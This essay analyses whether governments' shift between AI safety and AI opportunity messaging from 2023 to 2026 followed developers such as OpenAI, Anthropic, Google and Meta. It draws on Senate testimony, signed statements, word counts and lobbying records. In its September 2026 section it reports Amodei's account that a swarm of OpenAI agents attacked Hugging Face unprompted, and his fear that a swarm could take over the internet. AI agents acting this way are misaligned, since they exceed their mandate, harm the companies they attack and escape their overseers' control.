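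Governments that want to promote AI don't always call it an opportunity. The New Delhi declaration uses forms of "adopt" seven times, while the Bletchley declaration never uses the word. In New Delhi, governments also kept some of the old concern under another name, using "secure" or "security" three times in the body of the declaration. Counting only "safety" would miss both, as well as the difference between Bletchley's potential for "catastrophic" harm and New Delhi's "potential security aspects".

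## What the developers said, 2023 to 2025

Only some developers changed their message much between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023 and argued against it in 2025. Anthropic talked more about American dominance over time but kept warning of danger. Google had talked about both AI's dangers and its opportunities from the start, and Meta never endorsed the warning that AI could cause human extinction. If officials took their new message from the developers, the developers should have changed theirs first, and in the same direction.

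### Altman's two appearances in the Senate

Sam Altman testified to the US Senate as head of OpenAI in May 2023 and again in May 2025. In 2023, he urged Congress to regulate AI (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*). He proposed a new federal agency to license and audit models, particularly those with dangerous capabilities. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be to set up a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process" for AI. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

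A licence is a form of prior approval, so Altman was rejecting something close to his own proposal. Cruz had called the process heavy-handed and tied it to the EU, and Altman might have given a milder answer to a neutral question. Some of his other answers were milder. When Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no and that "some policy is good". He also agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on the level of risk. But when Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the government's standards agency needed to set standards for AI, Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three witnesses said yes.

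Altman said he had become more afraid of regulation going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works". He told Cruz that a developer needs computing power, algorithms and data to make the best models. If American rules on training data were stricter than those elsewhere, he said, people would use a better product from another country. OpenAI had also changed. ChatGPT was about six months old in May 2023 and had more than 500 million weekly users by May 2025. By the summer of 2024, Goldman wrote, half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left, and by the second hearing nearly a fifth of the company worked in sales.

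The senators' focus had changed too. In 2023 a Judiciary subcommittee called its hearing "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence", and the witnesses included Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). In 2025 the Commerce Committee called its hearing "Winning the AI Race", and all four witnesses ran technology companies. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) pointed out that another party was now in power. Even so, the Democrats were not defending the old proposal, and Schatz said he did not think anyone on his side wanted European-style approval before release.

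Altman was partly answering the questions politicians chose to ask, so the hearings are weaker evidence of what he would have said unprompted. Still, he didn't defend any kind of licensing when Cruz gave him the chance.

Goldman noted that the 2025 testimony contained almost no references to AI safety, compared with dozens in 2023. That is true of Altman's spoken opening, in which he put aside his script and told a story about his boyhood computer in St Louis, but the text he submitted briefly addressed safety. In *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he wrote that the full potential of artificial general intelligence "won't be realized unless it's safe". He added that the capabilities behind scientific breakthroughs would also create new risks, and that OpenAI therefore tested its models relentlessly. The passage takes up about 40 of roughly 1,300 words, a slightly smaller share than von der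 Leyen gave to safety in Paris.

Most of the written testimony is about users, scientific progress, data centres and the need for an "American-led version of AI" to prevail over an authoritarian one. Altman was confident that artificial general intelligence would arrive within four years, "during President Trump's time in office", and he said less about its dangers than he had in 2023.

### Who signed the extinction statement

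Two weeks after Altman's first appearance, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a sentence that Sunak and von der Leyen would both quote. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the sentence was kept short to open up discussion, because people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks.

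The short text also made the statement easy to sign. It proposed no law, licence or pause, so rival companies could agree on it without accepting any limit on their work. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, also signed, as did Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who had praised Britain's plan for light regulation two months earlier. Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, signed too, although Ben Brooks of the same company complained that October about a narrow focus on "speculative risks".

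The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that "leaders from Meta have not signed". IT Brew (2023) reported that two winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, had signed, but that their fellow winner Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, had not.

Most developers had already declined to sign a more demanding text, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in training. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, by Héctor Pérez-Urbina of the University of Cambridge, reports that 18 of 19 leading AI executives and investors did not sign it, and treats this as a sign that they disagreed with the safety message. That seems too strong, because five of the 19, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, signed the extinction statement two months later. They accepted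 that AI might cause human extinction, but did not support a proposal that would have required them to pause training.

### Meta and Andreessen

Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who later attacked Biden's executive order, published an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023, within weeks of the extinction statement. In October, the month Sunak quoted that statement at the Royal Society, Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He wrote in it that "our enemy is the Precautionary Principle", the idea that people should hold back from a new technology until they have good reason to think it safe. Of the 14 texts by executives and investors that Pérez-Urbina analysed, the manifesto was the only one that did not acknowledge any concern about AI.

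A prominent investor who also sat on Meta's board had already made the full case against the safety message in 2023. Officials who later stopped talking about extinction could have drawn on it without waiting for Altman to change his mind. When politicians in 2023 cited "the developers", they mostly meant the three companies whose chief executives had signed the statement.

Meta was less hostile in practice than its absence from the extinction warning suggests. It promised to test its models for severe risks when it joined the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024. Its appeal to rivalry with China also predates ChatGPT by years. Abiri cites notes that Mark Zuckerberg prepared for a Senate hearing in 2018, when the company was still called Facebook. Zuckerberg planned to call American technology companies a "key asset for America" and to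 warn that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. He was defending the company against a possible break-up and privacy rules, but the argument applies equally to rules on AI.

### OpenAI after the first hearing

Altman's public message changed well before the second hearing. In July 2024 he published "Who will control the future of AI?" in The Washington Post, which presented AI development as a contest between democratic and authoritarian countries. That September, in his essay "The Intelligence Age", he predicted that "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now".

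Altman repeated both ideas in his written testimony to the Senate in 2025. It describes the Intelligence Age as a time "when everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life today", almost the same wording as in his essay "The Intelligence Age". It also returns to the July essay's theme of American-led AI prevailing over authoritarian AI. Both essays came out before Trump's election victory and DeepSeek's rise, so neither event can have prompted these themes. The essays do not show when Altman stopped supporting licensing.

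OpenAI set out its proposals for the new administration on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office and the same day Starmer launched Britain's AI plan. In the announcement, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its "Economic Blueprint" would show how the United States could "maximize AI's benefits, bolster national security, and drive economic growth". In the blueprint, OpenAI (2025) promised that AI would "catalyze a reindustrialization across the country". The blueprint links to "The Intelligence Age" and an OpenAI paper from autumn 2024 on the economics of AI infrastructure, so the company was at least partly reusing material from before the election.

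Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, opened the blueprint by comparing the early car industries of Britain and America. PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Blueprint’ Calls on US to ‘Act Big’ on AI* quotes his argument that Britain had some of the first cars but held the industry back with regulation, while in America government and business worked together. In Lehane's comparison, the government's job is to help the industry grow, whereas in 2023 Altman had wanted an agency that could refuse companies permission.

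The blueprint asked for more than deregulation. AGORA's *AI in America* summarises it as seeking nationwide rules, common export policies and steps to secure frontier models. OpenAI still took the misuse or theft of powerful models seriously, but mostly as a national security issue, as Trump's officials would in their AI Action Plan that July.

OpenAI was more direct when it submitted its advice on that plan in March 2025. Lehane (2025) began the document by quoting Trump's January order on American dominance in AI. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", according to Abiri, and proposed a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" between companies and the federal government. It also wanted protection from the AI bills that many states were considering. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with the many times Altman had asked for regulation.

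OpenAI (2025) called its aim "freedom of intelligence" in its summary for the public, meaning people's freedom to use and benefit from AI as it advances. Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan* (2025) described the proposals as looser regulation at home and tighter restrictions on China.

### Anthropic's two arguments

Anthropic always treated safety and competition with China as compatible. In July 2023 Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave threats to U.S. national security" within two or three years. As Abiri recounts, he also argued against a pause in American development, saying a pause would hand power to adversaries with different values. This was 18 months before DeepSeek's success, during the period when governments were most willing to talk about catastrophe.

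At Bletchley that November, Amodei described Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for strengthening safeguards as its models become more capable. Eleven months later he published "Machines of Loving Grace", a long and hopeful essay about what powerful AI could do. Pérez-Urbina found that the essay also challenges the idea that technology brings progress automatically, and proposes remedies for AI's risks that are not mainly technological. Pérez-Urbina classes it as "benign" optimism, unlike Altman's essay of the month before.

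Amodei also combined concerns about safety and competition when he called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" in February 2025. He named three subjects that leaders should have discussed with more urgency: keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states in AI, dealing with AI's security risks, and preparing for its effects on the economy. The developer that criticised the summit most openly for neglecting danger therefore put the race with authoritarian states first. Vance, speaking at the same summit, also wanted to keep AI out of hostile hands, but he did not share Amodei's concern about the models themselves.

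In its submission of 6 March 2025, Anthropic supported the administration's effort to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance". It warned that an energy shortage could force American developers to move abroad. It also wanted federal agencies to build "robust capabilities to rapidly assess any powerful AI system", much the same job governments had given their safety institutes after Bletchley.

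Abiri uses these quotations to argue that the whole industry had adopted national security language that leads to deregulation. That argument fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, since testing every powerful model would keep the government involved in AI. Abiri chose the phrases to support a case against the AI race, so they do not show how much each company wrote about danger. But they show that Anthropic was willing to use the word "dominance", which had become the administration's word for its goal.

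### Google's two voices

Google's message in 2025 was less of a reversal than OpenAI's, because some of its executives had stressed opportunity and others safety since at least 2023. In May of that year, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, talked to Sunak about growth.

Pichai's view of regulation had shifted over a longer period. In January 2020, in "Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI", he wrote that good rules would consider "safety, explainability, fairness and accountability". In "A golden age of innovation", published for the Paris summit in February 2025, he wrote that successful policy "addresses risks, without stymying innovation, progress and the positive impacts".

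A week before the summit, Hassabis and James Manyika, another Google executive who had signed the extinction statement, wrote that democracies should lead in AI. Abiri notes that Google dropped its 2018 promise not to use AI for weapons at about the same time. This brought Hassabis closer to the administration's language on national security, but it doesn't mean he had stopped believing the warning he signed, since a person who thinks AI might be as dangerous as nuclear war has reason to care which governments control it.

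In its March submission, Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, as OpenAI had. It also welcomed the goal of American AI dominance in the words of Trump's order. All three companies had now repeated or closely paraphrased that goal, and the wording clearly came from the White House. The White House had asked for advice on a plan to carry out the order, and Just Security lists many other respondents, from the Business Roundtable to the Center for Democracy & Technology. A company that wanted to influence the plan would naturally start from the president's aims.

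### Scoring the executives' essays

Pérez-Urbina tried to measure the change, which is useful because quotations can make almost any company look consistent or inconsistent. He collected book chapters, articles and blog posts of at least 750 words, published since 2017 by 19 people who decide how AI is funded and built. He found 32 texts and analysed two by each of the seven people who had written most on the subject.

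He looked for what he calls the "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine", an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He labelled individual sentences, which count towards the doctrine if, for example, the author treats technology as what drives progress or dismisses a concern about AI. They count against it if the author acknowledges a risk or proposes a solution that is not mainly technological. The labels he considers most important count double, and he adjusts every total for the length of the text.

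In Pérez-Urbina's worked example, a 2,000-word text contains six sentences that present technology as the engine of progress, which count double, and four that overvalue efficiency, which count once. That is three and two per 1,000 words, or 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. Answers that play down concerns add two points, bringing the total in favour to 10. If the sentences on the other side total 5 points, the text scores 10 − 5 = 5. He also measures balance by dividing the smaller total by the sum of both, which gives 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33. An even split would give 0.5.

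Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one, and four of those five also became less balanced. After ChatGPT came out, the scores spread further apart in both directions. The score fell for Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later ran Microsoft's AI division. His later text was an article about containing AI.

The result sounds like direct support for the developer explanation, but the dates of the texts make it much less useful for that purpose.

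| Author | Role when Pérez-Urbina chose the texts | Earlier text | Later text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | Head of OpenAI | July 2024 | September 2024 |
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | November 2023 | October 2024 |
| Marc Andreessen | Investor | June 2023 | October 2023 |
| Vinod Khosla | Investor | September 2017 | September 2024 |
| Sundar Pichai | Head of Google | January 2020 | February 2025 |
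| Mustafa Suleyman | Head of Microsoft AI | September 2023 | January 2024 |
| Hemant Taneja | Investor | March 2018 | January 2022 |

Only Khosla and Pichai have one text from before ChatGPT and one from after it. Pichai's are from 2020 and 2025, so they cannot show whether his message changed between the Bletchley and Paris summits, and nobody else has a text from 2025. Altman's two essays appeared two months apart. Pérez-Urbina left out most spoken texts because they are harder to analyse. This excluded Altman's 2023 call for licensing, the starting point of the industry's best-known change of message. Three of the seven authors are investors who do not run companies that build frontier models.

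With two texts per author, the scores also depend a good deal on which texts were chosen. Pérez-Urbina warns that an author's purpose, audience and place of publication may explain a difference in scores, especially when the texts are close in time. For example, Amodei's earlier text was a speech about safeguards for a safety summit and his later one was an essay about AI's benefits, so different scores are to be expected.

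The scale also measures devotion to technology, which is different from whether a text emphasises safety or opportunity. An author who proposes a technological solution to a risk earns double points towards the doctrine. A developer who warned that AI might escape human control, and then called for more technical research on controlling it, could therefore score as more devoted to technology. Thirteen of the 14 texts mention a risk and then manage, justify or resolve it in a way that favours technology. Pérez-Urbina finds this pattern suspicious, and it can be a way to brush off criticism. But much AI safety research is technical work on technical problems, so the pattern does not by itself show that the authors were insincere.

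### How often OpenAI wrote "safe"

A larger count gives nearly the opposite impression of OpenAI. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted terms in 424 articles that the company published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. They treated related forms, such as "safe", "safety" and "safely", as one term.

| Term | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
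| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe, safety, safely | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Responsible | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| Governance | 0 | 33 | 18 | 5 |
| Ethics | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

OpenAI's use of "safe" and its variants rose by 79% from 2023 to 2024, the year Altman published his two essays. At its early 2025 pace, OpenAI would use them about 550 times over the full year, fewer than in 2024 but more than in 2023.

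These are raw totals, however, and Wilfley and colleagues did not adjust them for how much OpenAI published. If the company had published 100,000 words in 2023 and 250,000 in 2024, its use of "safe" would have fallen from 3.8 to 2.7 per 1,000 words, even though the total nearly doubled. A growing company with more products will usually publish more, so volume probably explains some of the increase. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because "responsible" and "governance" appeared less often in the same year, and more of the same kind of text should have made those words more common too.

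The counts also combine different meanings of the same word. "Policy" reached an early peak of 143 uses in 2017, though OpenAI was not especially interested in government then. In reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its next action. The article with the most uses of "ethics" announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included the word. "Safety" can refer to preventing human extinction or protecting children, or be part of the name of a company committee. Wilfley and colleagues found that OpenAI increasingly used "safety" in phrases about testing, security and compliance.

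OpenAI's own labels suggest steadier interest in safety. The company marked 13 of its news articles from 2023 as about safety, 10 from 2024 and 11 from roughly the first half of 2025. So the jump in 2024 probably came from longer articles, or from mentions of safety in articles about something else, such as a new product. The labels are not fully reliable either, because OpenAI has changed some after publication.

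Even with these weaknesses, the study makes it hard to claim that OpenAI stopped talking about safety. The company was publishing hundreds of references to it each year when Altman gave the subject three sentences in the Senate. OpenAI seems to have kept safety in its explanations of how it tested and released its models, but given it much lower priority when addressing politicians. A minister who listened mainly to Altman would probably have noticed a much larger change than a researcher who read the company's website.

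Wilfley and colleagues are more critical, arguing that OpenAI wrote so much about safety and so little about ethics that it narrowed the debate to technical risk and compliance and left out questions of justice. The British and American governments narrowed the work of their institutes in a similar way.

### What OpenAI told Brussels

OpenAI also gave governments different messages in 2023. Altman proposed licensing in the Senate, and about a week later he said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. He discussed existential threats with Sunak that same week. Reuters reported the threat to leave, and Abiri cites it as an early case of a developer resisting regulation.

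In June 2023 TIME reported, from documents released under freedom of information rules, that OpenAI had privately lobbied EU officials to soften the AI Act. In 2022 the company had argued that officials should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. The European Parliament's version of the law later included some changes similar to those OpenAI had requested, but the final Act still regulated general-purpose models.

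Altman's public and private positions were not strictly contradictory. He wanted licences for models with dangerous capabilities, and he could reasonably have thought that GPT-3 had none. The European rules for high-risk systems dealt with specific uses of AI, and the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee all the ways customers will use it. But it was convenient for OpenAI to support strict rules that no one had yet drafted while opposing stricter treatment under a law that was nearly finished.

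OpenAI's public message in 2025 was much closer to the case for lighter rules it had made to European officials in 2022 than to Altman's 2023 request to the Senate for tougher ones. Its private position may have changed less than its public one.

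## Did officials follow the companies?

In 2023 several governments turned to safety after developers had. It is much less clear that governments were following developers when they turned to opportunity, because some did so before OpenAI's public message changed.

### The order of events

The table lists each speaker's first statement since the start of 2023 that clearly put either safety or opportunity first. The last column compares each government only with OpenAI and Anthropic, because Google and Microsoft were already talking about both themes in spring 2023.

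| Speaker | First clearly safety-led statement | First clearly opportunity-led statement | Who moved first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 24 May 2023: Sunak's joint statement with three chief executives | 29 March 2023: white paper; then, after the turn to safety, 13 January 2025: Starmer's speech | Too close to tell in either direction |
| White House | 21 July 2023: Biden on the voluntary commitments | 23 January 2025: Trump's order on AI dominance | Companies in both directions, but see below |
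| Senate working group | None | 15 May 2024: plan to spend $32 billion a year | Officials |
| European Commission | 13 September 2023: von der Leyen's address to the European Parliament | January 2024: her Davos speech | Companies on safety, officials on opportunity |
| France | 9 November 2026: Paris Call for AI safety and security | 14 June 2023: Macron at VivaTech | Companies on safety, officials on opportunity |
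| OpenAI | 16 May 2023: Altman in the Senate | September 2024: "The Intelligence Age" | |
| Anthropic | 24 May 2023: the joint statement with Sunak | October 2024: "Machines of Loving Grace" | |
| Google | 24 May 2023: Hassabis in the same statement | 29 March 2023: a DeepMind executive's praise for the white paper | |
| Microsoft | 30 May 2023: two executives sign the extinction statement | 29 March 2023: the head of Microsoft UK's praise for the white paper | |

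Altman asked senators for a licensing agency two months before Biden announced the voluntary commitments and four months before von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement. It is harder to tell whether British officials followed the companies, because Sunak's joint statement came only eight days after Altman's testimony, officials had already mentioned existential risk in March, and accounts conflict over who raised the subject in Downing Street.

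Macron turned to opportunity about 15 months before Altman's essay, von der Leyen about eight months before it, and the senators about four. South Korea had widened its summit's agenda by April 2024. Its officials are not in the table because they presented safety and innovation together from the start.

Starmer spoke four months after Altman's essay, but his government had commissioned the growth plan two months before the essay. Trump's order also came after the essay, but he had promised to repeal Biden's order back in December 2023. At that time, OpenAI's best-known public request was still for licensing. The table's conclusion about the White House is therefore correct only if the change began with Trump's own order.

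Meta's message was never clearly safety-led, so officials can't have been following its example when they shifted from safety to opportunity. Meta may still have given them arguments to use once they wanted them.

Published statements also leave out private lobbying. OpenAI was asking European officials for lighter treatment in 2022, before any of the opportunity-led statements in the table. If officials were following what companies told them in private, the order would be reversed. But the Commission heard OpenAI's request and still backed binding rules for general-purpose models in 2023, so private lobbying had at most a delayed effect on its message.

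### Who borrowed whose words

Shared wording is better evidence of copying than dates are. Sunak and von der Leyen both read out the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, and both pointed to the developers who had signed it. Although the developers didn't publish the sentence, it would have been much less useful to a head of government without their signatures.

Companies also supplied some of the estimates and forecasts that officials used to promote AI's opportunities. The £400 billion estimate in Britain's growth plan came from a report on Google's impact on the country. Von der Leyen based her forecast of human-like reasoning by 2026 on statements by Amodei, Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

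In Paris, Vance promised fair treatment for "little tech", a slogan of Andreessen and Horowitz's investment firm, which had published "The Little Tech Agenda" in July 2024. His use of the phrase is better evidence of their influence than their dinner with Trump, though Vance had worked in venture capital and may already have agreed with them.

Trump set "dominance" as a goal in his January 2025 order, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all repeated or paraphrased it when they advised the White House in March. Companies supplied officials with warnings, forecasts and estimates, but in the best-documented case of one side adopting the other's political goal, the companies adopted Trump's.

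### Meetings

British departments publish lists of ministers' meetings, which usually name the company and give a few words on the subject. These lists prove that companies had access to ministers, but showing influence would also require evidence that a minister later said or did something different, for a reason connected to the meeting.

Sunak's meeting of 24 May 2023 comes closest to showing that officials followed the companies. The next month his government announced a safety summit and turned its taskforce towards safety. But if TIME's sources are right, Sunak was already worried before the meeting, and Britain was already planning the summit. Macron met Altman that May and continued to promote French AI companies.

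The meetings had more effect on practical matters. British officials dropped their request for the models' weights partly to keep relations with the companies friendly. The companies therefore influenced what the government asked for, but this doesn't show that they decided what ministers said in speeches.

### Investors and executives as advisers

Governments also took advice from people with money or careers in technology, such as Matt Clifford and Ian Hogarth in Britain. In Washington, the venture capitalist David Sacks became Trump's chief adviser on AI and signed the AI Action Plan with two other officials.

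The advisers' backgrounds do not predict their advice very well. Clifford, an investor, worked on both the Bletchley summit and the growth plan, each time at the request of ministers. Hogarth had warned about the race to general intelligence before ministers chose him to run the safety taskforce. Ministers seem to have chosen advisers who suited policies they already wanted. Still, trade unions and civil rights groups rarely get such access, and it probably affected the details. Clifford's plan offers much more to start-ups and data centre builders than to people worried about biased software.

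Sacks's role is stronger evidence of industry influence, since he held office and helped write the policy. But he did not represent the largest developers, whose interests differed from those of investors in small companies. If investors shaped the Trump administration's message, one part of the industry influenced officials to the detriment of another.

### Britain's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

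Kyle signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. Neither was legally binding. Each company agreed to look for uses of its models in public services and to keep working with the AI Security Institute. OpenAI also agreed to explore investment in British AI infrastructure.

The memoranda came too late to have caused the change of message. Starmer had already told frontier developers in January that Britain wanted to be their best partner in the world, and the agreements put that offer into practice. They gave the companies access to a large potential customer and provided ministers with an announcement about growth.

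The agreements may have had more effect on legislation. The promised consultation on binding rules had still not begun when ministers signed with OpenAI, and it is awkward to negotiate investment with a company while drafting a law to restrain it. But nothing in the agreements shows that either company asked for a delay.

### Requests that governments turned down

Officials ignored companies often enough to rule out the idea that they simply did what developers wanted. In 2023 the US, the EU and Britain accepted the developers' warning about AI, but none of them set up the licensing agency that Altman had described to the Senate. Biden required the largest developers to report to the government, the EU required them to assess and reduce systemic risks, and Britain imposed no requirements.

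Officials also turned down requests for lighter rules. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked Washington to override state laws on AI. The House passed a ban on state regulation, but the Senate rejected it. Officials had also disappointed Amodei, who complained in February 2025 that the Paris summit had treated AI's security risks with too little urgency.

Officials refused both the strict regulation Altman wanted in 2023 and the protection from state laws OpenAI wanted in 2025, so it is hard to describe them as following the developers. These cases do not show that companies lacked power, because a company can lose on a public request and still benefit when governments do not write rules.

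### Adjusting to a new president

Companies clearly adapted to Trump, since they adopted his goal of AI dominance. Even Anthropic, which had warned about AI more consistently than its rivals, adopted it.

The adjustment won Anthropic little goodwill. By September 2026 the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk and the government had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). The adjustment also did not last. That month the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI publicly asked for something the president opposed. This helps test the developer explanation, because the companies were now changing direction and officials could choose whether to follow.

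### The call for restraint in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

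He proposed three steps, which could overlap:

1. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and wanted governments to require it of other companies.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, since some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
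3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify what the other was doing.

Amodei did not want companies to stop training models. He said a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. This helps explain why he signed the extinction statement but not the open letter calling for a pause.

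Other executives replied within hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Hassabis thought the details needed work but "the direction is correct". Berkowitz wrote that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the March 2023 letter.

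A week later, Bensinger and Seetharaman (2026) wrote in the Reuters report *Ten days that changed the course of AI* that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had "called to slow the development of increasingly capable AI systems". This slightly overstates Microsoft's position. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to "a handful of entities" controlling it, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026).

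Two other powerful executives opposed the idea. Mark Zuckerberg thought that each company should make its own models safe, and that companies already had good reasons to do so. Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, said, "we don't need any new laws, we don't need new regulations".

OpenAI's position had changed greatly. In March 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed a voluntary partnership with the government. Days before Amodei's essay, he wrote that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements and would support international rules on when development should slow or stop. Altman, who told the Senate in 2025 that prior approval of AI systems would be disastrous, now wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

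Critics doubted the companies' motives. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. It also questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Sacks, by then out of government, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for officials, and wrote that otherwise their call would look like "another bid for regulatory capture" or an "election-season psyop". Altman, however, said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

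### Trump's refusal and partial retreat

Duster (2026) reported in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* that on 13 September Trump blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen. The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

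Altman had met Trump the week before, on the sidelines of a Republican convention in Dallas, according to a person who spoke to the Associated Press. What they discussed is not public. If Altman, one of the most important executives in the industry, argued for restraint, he did not persuade Trump.

Huang had more success, or at least Trump agreed with him more. On the day of the "hoax" post, Trump phoned him during a podcast interview, and the two agreed on speakerphone that people were too alarmed about AI. Trump had already attacked the warnings in public, so he seems to have been looking for support more than advice.

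At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump said of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." He rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it, but also said the United States would watch the technology closely and try to lead safely and responsibly, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November, around the time of the midterm elections, he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters.

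Trump had not accepted Amodei's programme. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that at talks with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. Xi's position was closer than Trump's to that of the American developers, but he was hardly following them. Chinese state media had accused Amodei of using Cold War tactics to protect an American monopoly.

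Trump's words were also a poor guide to what his government was doing. His administration called the danger a hoax but was already checking models for it. It had finalised a voluntary testing framework in August, before the executives spoke, and Trump boasted that it had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

### Macron's Paris Call

Macron's response was much more favourable. He hosted a meeting on 9 November, which about 50 people joined by video, including Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the resulting declaration was signed by France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and by ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta did not sign, and neither did Google, although Hassabis had supported pacing.

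Like the Bletchley Declaration, the Paris Call opens with AI's benefits but makes most of its commitments about safety. The text, published by the Élysée, describes reliable systems as "unprecedented drivers" of progress. Its signatories then commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Companies promised ways to shut their systems down, but the signatories set no shared limits on risk, a decision governments had also put off after Seoul. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak.

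Macron's speech to the UN in September suggests he had a more independent motive for this than following the developers. He wanted every region to have its own computing power and models, and said countries must be able to audit AI "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". He had worried about dependence on foreign companies since 2023, and testing their models fitted that concern. By late November he was arguing that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before they could sell in a market, which went further than the voluntary text they had signed.

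Britain had started the safety summits but was not among the first six countries to sign. The United States did not sign either, though its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Britain's absence is weak evidence of indifference, since it already had an institute testing frontier models and 18 heads of state and government had signed within two weeks. It does show that leadership had moved from Britain, whose prime minister turned the executives' warning into an international summit in 2023, to France, whose president did the same in 2026.

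### The special summit in Barbados

The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, cited the developers much as Sunak had in 2023, saying that leading companies were themselves sounding the alarm and that "we have a responsibility to take those warnings seriously", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). In September he had said that nobody could ignore the concerns of people on the front lines of the technology, the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) reported.

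Guterres urged governments to develop a shared framework for managing AI risk within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). This overlaps with what Amodei had asked for. But the summit's call to action also urged governments and companies to invest in AI in poorer countries, and participants proposed regional pools of chips that those countries could share. The agenda covered both safety and access to AI, as it had at Seoul.

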